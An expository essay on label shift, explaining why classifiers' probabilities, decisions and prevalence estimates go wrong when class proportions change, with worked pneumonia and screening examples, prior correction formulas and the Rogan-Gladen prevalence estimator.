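# Label shift: why classifiers fail when class proportions change, and when it matters in use

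## What learning algorithms assume about their data, and what label shift changes

Label shift is a change in how common each class is among the cases a classifier receives, while the cases within each class stay as they were. A classifier is a program that assigns cases to classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, or patients with and without a disease. Developers usually fit it to examples whose classes they already know, so its output depends partly on how common each class was in those examples. If those proportions later change, its probabilities, its decisions and any counts based on its output can be wrong, even though each case could have come from the training data.

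Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give a hypothetical example in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. In August, a team uses the previous year's chest X-rays to train a model to detect pneumonia. In that training set, 0.1% of patients have the disease. For several months the model flags about 0.1% of patients in the clinic, but in January it flags 5%. The model hasn't changed, so the incoming X-rays must have changed, and an outbreak would explain it. It is harder to say how many patients have pneumonia. Because the disease was very rare in the training data, the model presumably still tends to classify doubtful images as healthy, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true share is above 5%.

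### Why low training error usually means low error later

A learning algorithm starts from pairs of an input x (an X-ray) and a label y (pneumonia or not). A loss function scores each prediction, in the simplest case 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The algorithm then searches a family of candidate functions for the one with the lowest average loss on the training pairs. The developers want a low risk, meaning the expected loss over every case that the underlying distribution can produce. They cannot compute the risk because they do not know that distribution, so they use the training average in its place. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, therefore call the method an "induction principle".

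The law of large numbers justifies the substitution, because the mean of many independent draws from one distribution approaches the mean of that distribution. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error for a given number of examples. For a fixed classifier and a loss between 0 and 1, the probability that the average loss on n examples differs from the risk by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.02, this probability is less than one in a thousand.

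The bound covers only a fixed classifier, meaning one chosen without looking at the examples. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe a program that memorises every training label and answers "1" for everything else. It makes no training errors, but on a simple task with two equally common classes it is wrong half the time on new cases. Theorists deal with this by restricting the family of functions so that the training average converges to the risk for all of them at once. Practitioners mostly keep some labelled cases out of the fitting and test on those, where the simple bound applies.

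Either way, the argument needs the IID assumption (independent and identically distributed), under which all cases, in training and in use, come independently from one distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf place no restriction on the distribution's shape, but they require it to stay the same over time. An error rate measured on August's test cases therefore describes performance on August's distribution. For example, a program that calls every patient healthy has an error rate equal to the share of patients who are ill. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia in August and 5% have it in January, the program's error rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, even though it is equally useless in both months.

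### The basic measures on one set of counts

Most of the argument about label shift turns on which measures move with the class proportions. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested one product at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, on 940 adults who had also had a CT scan. One of its targets was consolidation or opacity, a dense area in the lung that pneumonia often causes. The counts were these:

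| | Software flags it | Software does not flag it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding present | 133 | 39 | 172 |
| Finding absent | 141 | 627 | 768 |
| Total | 274 | 666 | 940 |

A confusion matrix is a table with true classes in rows and predicted classes in columns. The class prior, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that belong to a class, regardless of input. Here, 172 of 940 patients are ill, or 18.3%. Sensitivity is the share of positives that the software flags (133 of 172, 77%), and specificity is the share of negatives that it leaves unflagged (627 of 768, 82%). Precision, which medicine calls positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive (133 of 274, 49%). Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within a single row, so they don't depend on the proportion of ill to healthy patients. Precision is calculated within a column,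 which includes both groups, so adding healthy patients to the sample lowers it even when the software stays the same.

A classifier's yes-or-no answer usually comes from comparing a score with a decision threshold. In many classifiers, the score is an estimate of the posterior, which is the probability of a class given the input. The X-ray software has a default threshold of 0.50. Basar and colleagues had only its yes-or-no output, so they could not compute the two common measures of its scores.

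The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means no better than chance. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, for example, about 30% should turn out to be ill. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but makes every predicted risk half what it should be. Calibration also depends on which cases the model is applied to. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) points out that a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated for two samples that differ by label shift.

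### Two ways to write one distribution

If the distribution may change in any way whatever, nothing can help. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, illustrates this with photographs of cats and dogs. Suppose the photographs stay the same but from tomorrow every "cat" counts as a dog and every "dog" as a cat. Without new labels, nobody could distinguish this from a world in which nothing had happened. So any method for handling change has to begin by assuming that some part of the distribution stays put, and there are two natural ways to cut it into parts:

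p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The form p(y) p(x|y) describes picking a class with its prior probability, then drawing an input from the class-conditional distribution, which is the distribution of inputs within that class. The form p(x) p(y|x) describes drawing an input, then picking its label according to the posterior. If the distribution doesn't change, we can use whichever form is more convenient.

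Under label shift, the class proportions p(y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, more patients have pneumonia in January than in August, but X-rays of lungs with pneumonia look the same in both months. Methods for handling label shift usually also require that every class in the new data occurred in the training data. Label shift has a confusing number of other names, including prior probability shift, target shift, prevalence shift and, in a list that González and colleagues compiled, "global drift".

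Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and the posterior p(y|x) does not. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. A team that assumes covariate shift therefore treats the old posteriors as still correct. Lipton and colleagues show how this fails for a model whose only input is whether the patient coughs. A cough is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month, but coughing patients have pneumonia far more often in an epidemic, so a model with the old posterior will understate the risk for each of them.

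The relation between input and label can itself change, which researchers call concept shift. For example, when doctors changed the definition of sepsis from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, identical patients could receive different labels under the old and new definitions. Concept shift is easy to confuse with label shift because p(y|x) changes in both. González and colleagues distinguish them by the class-conditional distribution, p(x|y), which changes under concept shift but stays fixed under label shift. Butler and colleagues' scheme includes another combination, in which p(y) stays fixed but p(x|y) changes, as when a hospital buys a different scanner and the same disease produces different images.

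Label shift and covariate shift can both hold when the classes do not overlap. The input then determines the label, so every posterior is 0 or 1 whatever the class proportions are. A change in proportions alters the true posterior only for inputs that leave the label uncertain, so the harm label shift can do depends partly on how common those inputs are.

### Why a disease should look the same when it spreads

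We have reason to expect p(x|y) to stay the same when the label y causes the features x. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the hand movement that makes the image, so a program that reads the digit infers the cause from its effect. Diagnosis has the same structure, since a disease produces the symptoms from which a doctor or a model infers it.

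They then assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to think the other has changed. Where the label is the cause, the mechanism is p(x|y). People may start writing more 7s, for example, without writing them differently. The posterior p(y|x) combines the mechanism with the class prior, so it changes when either of them does. Where the input is the cause, the argument favours covariate shift instead. In predicting how a cell will splice a stretch of genetic sequence, for example, the sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery plausibly works the same way in all of them.

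This is only a reason for an expectation. Schölkopf and colleagues say that they prove no theorems, and they treat only the simplest setting, with one cause, one effect and no hidden factor affecting both. They also note, citing earlier work by Storkey, that the prior and the mechanism can both appear to change if cases enter the data because of their effects. For example, if a clinic began to X-ray only patients with a severe cough, pneumonia would make up a larger share of its cases, and those pneumonia cases would be more severe.

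Investigators also cannot tell from the inputs alone which kind of shift has occurred. In a fictional case from Butler and colleagues, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently and reweight the data to compensate. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment and the measurements themselves need adjusting. Butler and colleagues think most shifts in healthcare are mixed. Pure label shift is therefore an idealisation there, and the assumption that ill patients look the same when their disease is common as when it is rare needs checking for each disease.

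### Where changed proportions come from

Outbreaks and seasons can raise or lower the proportion of cases at a single place over time. The pneumonia model was trained on data from a period with few cases. In *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, Cho (2024) imagines the reverse, a model trained to predict COVID-19 from symptoms using data from the winter of 2021, when the disease was rampant. The model would overestimate the probability of COVID-19 in the winter of 2024, when there were far fewer infections.

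Moving a model to a new site can change class proportions much more abruptly. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected chest X-rays from three US hospital systems and found pneumonia in 34.2% of the images at one of them, against 1.2% and 1.0% at the others. The patients also differed in age, averaging 63 at the first and below 50 at the others. In the study by Basar and colleagues, too, prevalence was not the only difference between the four hospitals. The prevalence of consolidation ranged from 4.7% to 27.8%, and precision from 7% to 72%. Sensitivity ranged from 43% to 86%, which could be due to chance because some hospitals had so few positives (p = 0.25), but specificity ranged from 73% to 92%, which chance is unlikely to explain (p < 0.001). Under pure label shift, specificity should have stayed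 the same.

Researchers sometimes deliberately collect training data with unnatural class proportions. In a case-control study, they recruit a chosen number of people with a disease and a chosen number without it, because a random sample would contain too few patients. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) classifies this as label shift if the chance of entering the data depends only on the outcome, and as covariate shift if it depends only on the covariates. Real recruitment often meets neither condition. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. The two groups were easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else. But adjusting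 the class proportions could not fix the data, because the students bore little resemblance to the healthy men who would take the test.

Developers also change class proportions deliberately. When one class is rare, a model can look accurate by never predicting it, so developers often rebalance the classes by resampling or weighting the training data to make the rare class count for more. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested rebalancing on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. In the dataset on low blood glucose in intensive care, positives made up 1.85% of the measurements, and rebalancing raised their share of the training data to half. The test data kept their natural proportions. Across the datasets, rebalancing lowered AUC by an average of only 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, but generally made calibration worse.

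Randomly deleting common cases or duplicating rare ones changes the class proportions but leaves each class as it was, apart from sampling noise, so it produces nearly pure label shift before the model is used on real patients. (SMOTE, which Andersen and colleagues also tried, creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones, which alters the class too.) Image collections with equal numbers of photographs per category create the same mismatch, because the categories are not equally common in the world. A developer who rebalances knows the proportions before and after, and can in principle undo the change by prior correction, which multiplies each posterior by the ratio of new to old class prior and rescales. A hospital in the first weeks of an outbreak can't apply this correction directly, because it knows only the old prior.

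## Mathematical analysis of predicted probabilities and decisions

Anyone who knows both the old and the new class prior can correct a classifier's probabilities without retraining it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule in four lines. Write p for the training distribution and q for the deployment distribution. Bayes' rule, solved for the class-conditional distribution, gives for each class y

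p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

and, in deployment,

q(x|y) = q(y|x) q(x) / q(y)

Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal, so the right-hand sides must be equal too. Solving for the new posterior gives

q(y|x) = [p(x)/q(x)] · [q(y)/p(y)] · p(y|x)

The first factor compares how common this input is in the two distributions. For something like an X-ray nobody could work that out, but the factor is the same for every class, and the posteriors for one input have to sum to one. Dividing by the sum over all classes k therefore removes it:

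q(y|x) = [q(y)/p(y)] p(y|x) / Σₖ [q(k)/p(k)] p(k|x)

Saerens and colleagues call this formula well known. Elkan had proved the two-class version a year earlier in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), and found it remarkable because it lets people use a classifier on data from a different distribution than its training data. Elkan also stresses that the theorem concerns true probabilities. It holds regardless of how the learner produced its estimates, but the corrected probabilities are only as accurate as those estimates.

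Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy people gives a patient a score of 0.80, in a clinic where 2% of patients are ill. The formula multiplies 0.80 by 0.02/0.50, which gives 0.032, and the remaining 0.20 by 0.98/0.50, which gives 0.392. Dividing 0.032 by the sum of the two, 0.424, gives a probability of illness of about 0.075. Counting people gives the same answer. A score of 0.80 in a balanced sample means that the patient's findings are four times as common among the ill as among the healthy. If 4% of ill people and 1% of healthy people have them, then among 10,000 patients, 8 of the 200 who are ill and 98 of the 9,800 who are healthy have them, and 8 out of 106 is about 7.5%.

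### A constant on the log-odds scale

The correction is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability of the positive class divided by the probability of the negative class. Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, write the logarithm of the posterior odds as a sum:

log [p(1|x)/p(0|x)] = log [p(x|1)/p(x|0)] + log [p(1)/p(0)]

The first term on the right depends only on the class-conditional distributions, so label shift does not change it. The second depends only on the class prior and is the same for every case. A change in the prior therefore adds the same constant to every case's log-odds. In the example above, the constant is log(0.02/0.98), or −3.89, which lowers the patient's log-odds from 1.39 to −2.51. The same constant changes probabilities very unevenly. A score of 0.50 falls to 0.02, while a score of 0.999 falls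 only to 0.95.

With more than two classes, each class gets its own constant, the logarithm of the ratio of its new prior to its old one. A neural network usually computes a raw score called a logit for each class before converting these scores to probabilities, so a user can add each constant to the logit for its class. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that for two classes this is the same as moving the decision threshold.

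### Where a model stores the class prior

The formula is applied to a model's outputs, so a user doesn't need to know where the model encodes the old prior. Knowing is still useful because the location determines how cleanly the prior can be removed.

A naive Bayes classifier estimates the probability of each feature value within each class, assuming that features are independent within a class, and then multiplies these probabilities by the class's frequency in the training data. As Elkan points out, changing the class proportions of the training set changes only that frequency. The model can therefore be corrected by replacing one number per class.

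Logistic regression models the log-odds as an intercept plus a weighted sum of the features, so if that model is correct, the constant is added to the intercept and the slopes don't change. Epidemiologists have relied on this for decades in case-control studies. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the result, which goes back to Prentice and Pyke in 1979. If cases enter the sample with probability p₁ and controls with probability p₀, the logistic model still holds within the sample, with the same slopes but with log(p₁/p₀) added to the intercept. A study that takes all 200 ill people from the population above and 200 of the 9,800 healthy ones has p₁/p₀ = 49, so its intercept is too high by 3.89, the same constant as before with the opposite sign. Researchers can use the slopes to estimate how much a risk factor multiplies the odds of disease even if they don't know p₁ and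 p₀, but they can't estimate anyone's actual risk without correcting the intercept, which requires knowing p₁/p₀.

When two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the logistic model holds exactly, and Guéneau and colleagues prove that changing the class proportions then changes only the intercept. They also fitted a logistic regression to simulated data, weighting the examples so that both classes counted equally. Its predictions were close to those of the unweighted model with a different intercept.

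A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to assign each case to a leaf, then predicts from the class frequencies among the training cases at that leaf. These frequencies therefore depend on both the evidence and the prior. According to a posting in KDnuggets (2001), a data-mining newsletter, if the minority class is twice as common in an enriched training set as in nature, a leaf should need twice as many minority examples as majority examples before it gets the minority label. This rule is exact if "twice as common" refers to the odds, and close enough if it refers to the proportion and the class is rare. The choice of questions depends much less on the prior. Elkan proved that one criterion for choosing them, based on the square root of p(1−p), picks the same question whatever the class proportions are, and argued that the effect on other common criteria is usually small.

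### The cost of leaving the probabilities uncorrected

A wrong probability changes a yes-or-no decision only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, a test might use a single measurement x that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean +1 among positives and −1 among negatives. If the training data has equal numbers of positives and negatives, the log-odds of a positive are 2x, and the model flags every case with x above 0. If only 10% of cases are positive in use, the new prior adds log(1/9), or −2.20, to the log-odds, so the cut-off with the fewest errors is x = 1.10.

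Among 10,000 cases, the uncorrected model misses 159 of the 1,000 positives and raises 1,428 false alarms, for an error rate of 15.9%. The corrected cut-off gives 539 misses and 161 false alarms, or 7.0%. Always answering "negative" gives 1,000 errors, or 10%, so the uncorrected model has a higher error rate than this even though its sensitivity and specificity are both 84%.

But the corrected cut-off gets its low error rate by missing more than half of the positives, which few doctors would call an improvement. Elkan's rule for decisions takes costs into account. If correct answers cost nothing, the best policy is to flag a case when its posterior is at least

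cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A bank may therefore be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In the two-normal example, the uncorrected cut-off at x = 0 flags every case whose true probability is above 10%, which is the best policy if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. At 2% prevalence, the same cut-off would be best if a miss were 49 times as bad. Leaving a balanced model uncorrected implicitly sets this ratio, which changes whenever the prevalence does.

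Some developers rebalance their training data to get this effect. By Elkan's formula, a developer who wants to make a threshold of 0.5 act like one of 0.1 multiplies the number of negatives by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the data as they are and applying the cost-based threshold to the resulting probabilities, which keeps the prior and the costs separate. I think this is also better for label shift, since a hospital may need to update one without changing the other.

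The loss shrinks quickly as the class means move farther apart. In the next table, only the class means change, while the training set is still balanced and the prevalence is still 10%.

| Class means | Error, uncorrected | Error, best cut-off | Cases whose decision changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 and +1 | 15.9% | 7.0% | 16.5% |
| −2 and +2 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| −3 and +3 | 0.14% | 0.08% | 0.12% |

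At this prevalence, the correction reverses a decision only if the old score was between 0.50 and 0.90. Few cases fall in that range when the classes are well separated. The log-odds then rise faster with x, so the range covers a narrower interval of x (1.10 units wide in the first row, 0.37 in the last), and that interval lies between the classes, where measurements are rare.

The ratio of errors falls much more slowly, from 2.3 in the first row to 1.8 in the last, and it never drops below about 1.7, however far apart the means are. In the last row, the uncorrected model makes about 1,350 errors per million cases, compared with about 770 at the best cut-off. Whether that difference is negligible depends on how serious each error is.

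### Which measures move

Label shift doesn't change a classifier's sensitivity or specificity if the threshold stays fixed. More generally, for any number of classes, the probability that a classifier chooses class i when the true class is k stays the same (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*), because the classifier's output depends only on x, and the distribution of x within class k doesn't change. AUC doesn't change either, because it is defined by comparing one randomly drawn positive with one randomly drawn negative, regardless of how many there are of each.

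Precision does depend on prevalence. With π for the share of positives,

precision = π · sensitivity / [π · sensitivity + (1 − π)(1 − specificity)]

Guéneau and colleagues prove that for any fixed classifier and threshold, the expected share of false alarms among flagged cases never decreases as π falls. Accuracy is a weighted average, π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · specificity, so it moves toward specificity as positives become rarer. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, changes with precision.

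The table below again uses the classes with means −1 and +1. This time the model was trained at 10% prevalence, and its cut-off stays at 1.10 when the prevalence changes.

| | 2% positive | 10% positive | 50% positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Specificity | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 93.0% | 72.1% |
| Precision | 34% | 74% | 96% |
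| F1 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Positives among cases with a score of 0.50 | 16% | 50% | 90% |

The last row shows calibration at one score. Accuracy and precision move in opposite directions here. A team that watches only accuracy would think the model had improved at 2% prevalence, even though two thirds of its alarms are false and always predicting negative would be more accurate, at 98%.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, warn against comparing accuracies from samples with different prevalences. Their example uses predictions of death in hospital from a public set of intensive-care records. The model's accuracy differed between African American and Caucasian patients. They separated the effect of different death rates from the effect of different predictions, and attributed the whole gap in accuracy to the death rates. At equal death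 rates the model did consistently worse for African American patients, which the raw accuracies did not show. The sample was too small to support a conclusion about intensive care in general, and they offer the example only as an illustration.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the model in the table keeps its AUC of 0.92 even as the probability that a case scored 0.50 is positive varies from 16% to 90%. The area under a curve of precision against sensitivity, however, depends on prevalence. So does a measure that Guéneau and colleagues use, the average sensitivity attainable under various limits on the share of false alarms. They prove that this average never rises as positives become rarer.

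### When an uncorrected classifier does no harm

Many users only need a ranking. A radiologist with time for 50 X-rays takes the 50 with the highest scores, and the correction can't change which ones those are because it adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds. In simulations by Guéneau and colleagues, logistic regressions trained with anything from 3% to 50% positives performed almost identically on the same test data, by a ranking-based measure. Andersen and colleagues likewise measured very small changes in AUC after rebalancing clinical data. The correction also can't make up for the radiologist's limited time. If 200 patients are ill instead of 20, a list of 50 will miss at least 150 of them.

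The argument requires every case on the list to come from the same deployment distribution. Suppose two hospitals use one balanced model and pool their lists, but 2% of patients are ill at the first hospital and 30% at the second. A score of 0.95 at the first means a 28% chance of illness, while a score of 0.80 at the second means a 63% chance, so the pooled list ranks these patients in the wrong order. The argument also requires that there be only two classes. Suppose a model gives one patient a 50% chance of flu and a 50% chance of COVID-19, and another a 40% chance of flu and a 60% chance of a cold. If COVID-19 becomes four times as common relative to the other two, the first patient's chance of flu drops to 20% and the second's stays at 40%, so a list ordered by the probability of flu would have to swap them.

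Label shift also changes few decisions when the classes are nearly separable, for the reason shown in the two-normal example. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) gives spam filtering as an example of such a task, since well-trained filters make very few mistakes. Even a large change in the share of spam would not change the yes-or-no decisions on most mail.

Choosing a threshold on current data makes the correction unnecessary for decisions, because for any threshold on the corrected scores, there is a threshold on the old scores that selects exactly the same cases. At 2% prevalence, for instance, a threshold of 0.50 on the corrected scores is equivalent to 0.98 on the scores of a model trained on balanced classes. A clinic that tries several thresholds on its own recent, labelled cases and keeps the best one therefore accounts for the shift without calculating the correction.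 Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, found that resampling the data, moving the threshold and changing the costs all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, the plot of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. These methods change which point on the curve is used, but don't improve the curve itself.

Unlike the formula, choosing the threshold by trial doesn't require accurate probabilities. Elkan recommends it for naive Bayes, whose scores are usually too close to 0 or 1 but mostly in the right order. However, the clinic needs enough labelled positives to choose well, and collecting them takes a long time when the disease is rare. It also has to choose a new threshold when the prevalence changes again. The scores themselves remain uncorrected, so any doctor who sees them still sees the wrong probabilities.

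### Where the formula breaks down

Prior correction assumes that the model's posteriors are correct for the training distribution, but real models estimate them with error. Sipka and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be overconfident because they overfit their training data. Suppose a model trained on balanced classes reports 0.995 for a patient when the correct probability under the training distribution is 0.98. At 2% prevalence, the correct probability is 50%, but the formula turns the model's 0.995 into 80%. This happens because a large shift moves the decision threshold to extreme scores, where a small error in probability is a large error in odds.

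*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) likewise points out that estimated probabilities are miscalibrated even without label shift, so correcting only for the prior isn't enough. The usual remedy is to recalibrate the model on held-out labelled cases from the old distribution, then apply the formula. As Flores and colleagues observe, a yes-or-no decision needs good calibration only around the threshold, and a team that can put bounds on the prevalence needs it only across the corresponding range of scores. For example, with a corrected threshold of 0.50 and a prevalence between 2% and 10%, a model trained on balanced classes needs good calibration only for scores between 0.90 and 0.98.

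Misspecified models are harder to correct. Logistic regression confines the effect of the class prior to the intercept only if the log-odds are a weighted sum of the chosen features. Fithian and Hastie illustrate the problem with an invented disease. One person in ten has a family history of it, and half the population eats oatmeal. Oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else, but the model has only one coefficient for oatmeal. When the model is fitted to the whole population, that coefficient is 1.4, so oatmeal appears to multiply the odds of disease by about 4. When it is fitted to equal numbers of cases and controls, the coefficient is −0.83, so oatmeal appears to cut the odds by more than half.

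Each fit is the best this model can do for its data. People whose probability is near one half have the most influence on a logistic regression fit, because a change in log-odds changes their probability the most. In the full population, only people with a family history have a noticeable risk, so they determine the coefficient. The balanced sample raises everyone's log-odds by 3.8, so the much larger group without a family history also influences the coefficient. Subtracting 3.8 from the intercept afterwards leaves the coefficient at −0.83. *Sequential Testing for Assessing the Incremental Value of Biomarkers* (2025) describes misspecification as common in practice and makes the same point about slopes, citing Xie and Manski (1989). This example is extreme, and experiments are needed to show how much damage misspecification does in a real model.

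A class may also have been so rare in training that the model never learned it properly. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied outcomes such as wars. Their data contained 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 (0.34%) were of pairs at war. They showed that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of such events, even with thousands of observations, because the few positives contain nearly all the information. Prior correction does not remove this error. For example, a model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, might give a patient a probability of 0.05% when the true probability is 0.1%. After the prior is corrected to January's 5%, the model reports 2.6% instead of 5%.

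Decision trees can lose a rare class. After growing a tree, the learner usually prunes branches that don't seem to improve accuracy, and Elkan notes that when all classes but one are rare, the C4.5 program often prunes the tree to a single leaf that always predicts the common class. That leaf gives every patient the same probability, and the correction can only change it to another probability shared by everyone. A leaf with no positives is worse, because its estimate is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any ratio of priors. Elkan suggests little or no pruning and smoothed estimates. One kind of smoothing adds one imaginary case of each class to every leaf, so no estimate is exactly zero.

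If a class is missing from the training data, its old prior is zero, so the ratio of its new prior to its old one is undefined. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 3* (2024) states the general condition that deployment cases must lie within the range of cases the training distribution can produce. A diagnostic model from 2018, for example, has no output for COVID-19, and correcting its priors would only redistribute those patients among the diseases it was trained on.

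All of this still assumes pure label shift. If that assumption holds and the training posteriors are right, the corrected probabilities for a large group of new cases will average out to the new class proportions. A user who knows those proportions can check this, and a mismatch means at least one of the two assumptions has failed. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021), in *Shift Happens*, use the same equality to adjust predictions after a shift of any kind. They change all the predictions just enough to make the averages match, and the right way to do so depends on how the user scores errors. Adding the same amounts to every case's probabilities is guaranteed not to worsen the Brier score, the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them gives the same guarantee for log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Either method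 can make the other score worse.

### Planning for the worst prior

Someone who doesn't know the new prior can choose a rule that limits the damage whatever it turns out to be. Saerens and colleagues describe this minimax rule in a sentence: use the decision rule that would be best under the least favourable prior. The reason it works is that a fixed cut-off has an error rate of

π · (share of positives missed) + (1 − π) · (share of negatives flagged)

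This is a straight line in π, so its highest point is at one end or the other, unless the two shares are equal and the line is flat. To make the worst case as mild as possible, the rule picks the cut-off at which they are equal. (If misses and false alarms have different costs, it equalises the expected costs instead.)

For the classes with means −1 and +1, the minimax cut-off is x = 0. The model learned this cut-off from balanced data, so the classifier that looked poor at 10% prevalence is the minimax rule. The table compares its error rate with those of two other cut-offs.

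| Cut-off | 2% positive | 10% positive | 20% positive | 50% positive | 90% positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (minimax) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.69 (best at 20%) | 5.2% | 7.9% | 11.2% | 21.2% | 34.6% |
| 1.10 (best at 10%) | 2.8% | 7.0% | 12.2% | 27.9% | 48.7% |
| Best possible | 1.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 15.9% | 7.0% |

The minimax rule has an error rate of 15.9% at every prevalence. At 2% prevalence, this is almost nine times the lowest possible error rate. The rule is therefore a poor choice for a screening clinic, since it greatly increases error at low prevalence to protect against a prevalence of 90%, which the clinic will never see.

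Guarding against the worst case adds much less error when the clinic has some knowledge of the prior. If it is sure that no more than 20% of its patients are ill, the least favourable prior it has to consider is 20%, and the cut-off of 0.69 keeps the error rate at or below 11.2% across that range. Flores and colleagues also ask experts for a lower and an upper bound, but they use the bounds to compare classifiers by their average performance instead of guarding against the worst case. They weight the log-odds of the prevalence evenly in this average, so the midpoint of a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is about 1 in 1,000. Saerens and colleagues mention the minimax rule only as a way to avoid estimating the new prior, and devote the rest of their paper to estimating it from unlabelled cases.

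## Mathematical analysis of estimated class proportions

Under label shift, a hospital can estimate its new class prior from the new X-rays without diagnosing anyone, then use it for prior correction. Sometimes the proportion itself is the goal. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, imagine an epidemic in which doctors treat patients with an antibody and the virus evolves resistance to it. Laboratories can't afford to test many samples for resistance, but they can sequence them, and a model can predict resistance from a sequence. Health officials want to know what share of the virus is resistant, and don't need the model to be right about any particular sample.

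### Why counting the flagged cases goes wrong

The obvious way to estimate a class's proportion is to use the share of cases that the classifier flags, which is called classify and count. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. A clinic then uses it on patients of whom 5% are ill. The classifier gives a score of 0.90 to everyone it flags and 0.10 to everyone else. These scores are the correct probabilities of illness for the training distribution.

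Of 1,000 patients, 50 are ill, and the classifier flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 healthy patients. That makes 140 flags, so the clinic would report a prevalence of 14%, almost three times the true figure. With π for the prevalence, the general formula is

flagged share = sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)

Testing a million patients would not help, because the flagged share would only settle more firmly on 14%.

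Averaging the scores gives a worse estimate here than counting flags. The average is 0.14 × 0.90 + 0.86 × 0.10, or 21.2%. Each of the 860 unflagged patients adds a tenth of a case to the total, which was right when half of all patients were ill but is far too much now.

| True prevalence | Share flagged | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| 20% | 26.0% | 30.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
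| 80% | 74.0% | 69.2% |
| 95% | 86.0% | 78.8% |

Counting gives the right proportion only when misses and false alarms are equal in number, which for this classifier happens at 50% prevalence. Both methods also understate changes in prevalence. If the prevalence doubles from 5% to 10%, the flagged share rises from 14% to 18%, an increase of less than a third.

Counting the cases a classifier flags can also underestimate how common a class is. In the pneumonia example from Lipton and colleagues, 0.1% of patients were ill in August. The model flagged about 0.1% of patients that month and 5% in January. A sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would fit the August figures, because the misses and false alarms would balance. At those rates, flagging 5% of patients in January would mean that 9.9% had pneumonia.

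### Solving for the prevalence

The formula for the flagged share has one unknown, so the clinic can solve it:

π = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the clinic this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80, which is 5%.

Epidemiologists had this correction long before machine learning researchers needed it. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they described the frequency of positive tests as "a bad estimate" of prevalence in the abstract. Lipton and colleagues trace the idea back further, to Gart and Buck's *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies* (1966). Lipton's group learned of this work only after submitting their own paper, which extends the method to any number of classes under the name black box shift estimation.

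With k classes there is one equation for each predicted class i:

share predicted as i = Σⱼ (share of class j that the classifier calls i) · q(j)

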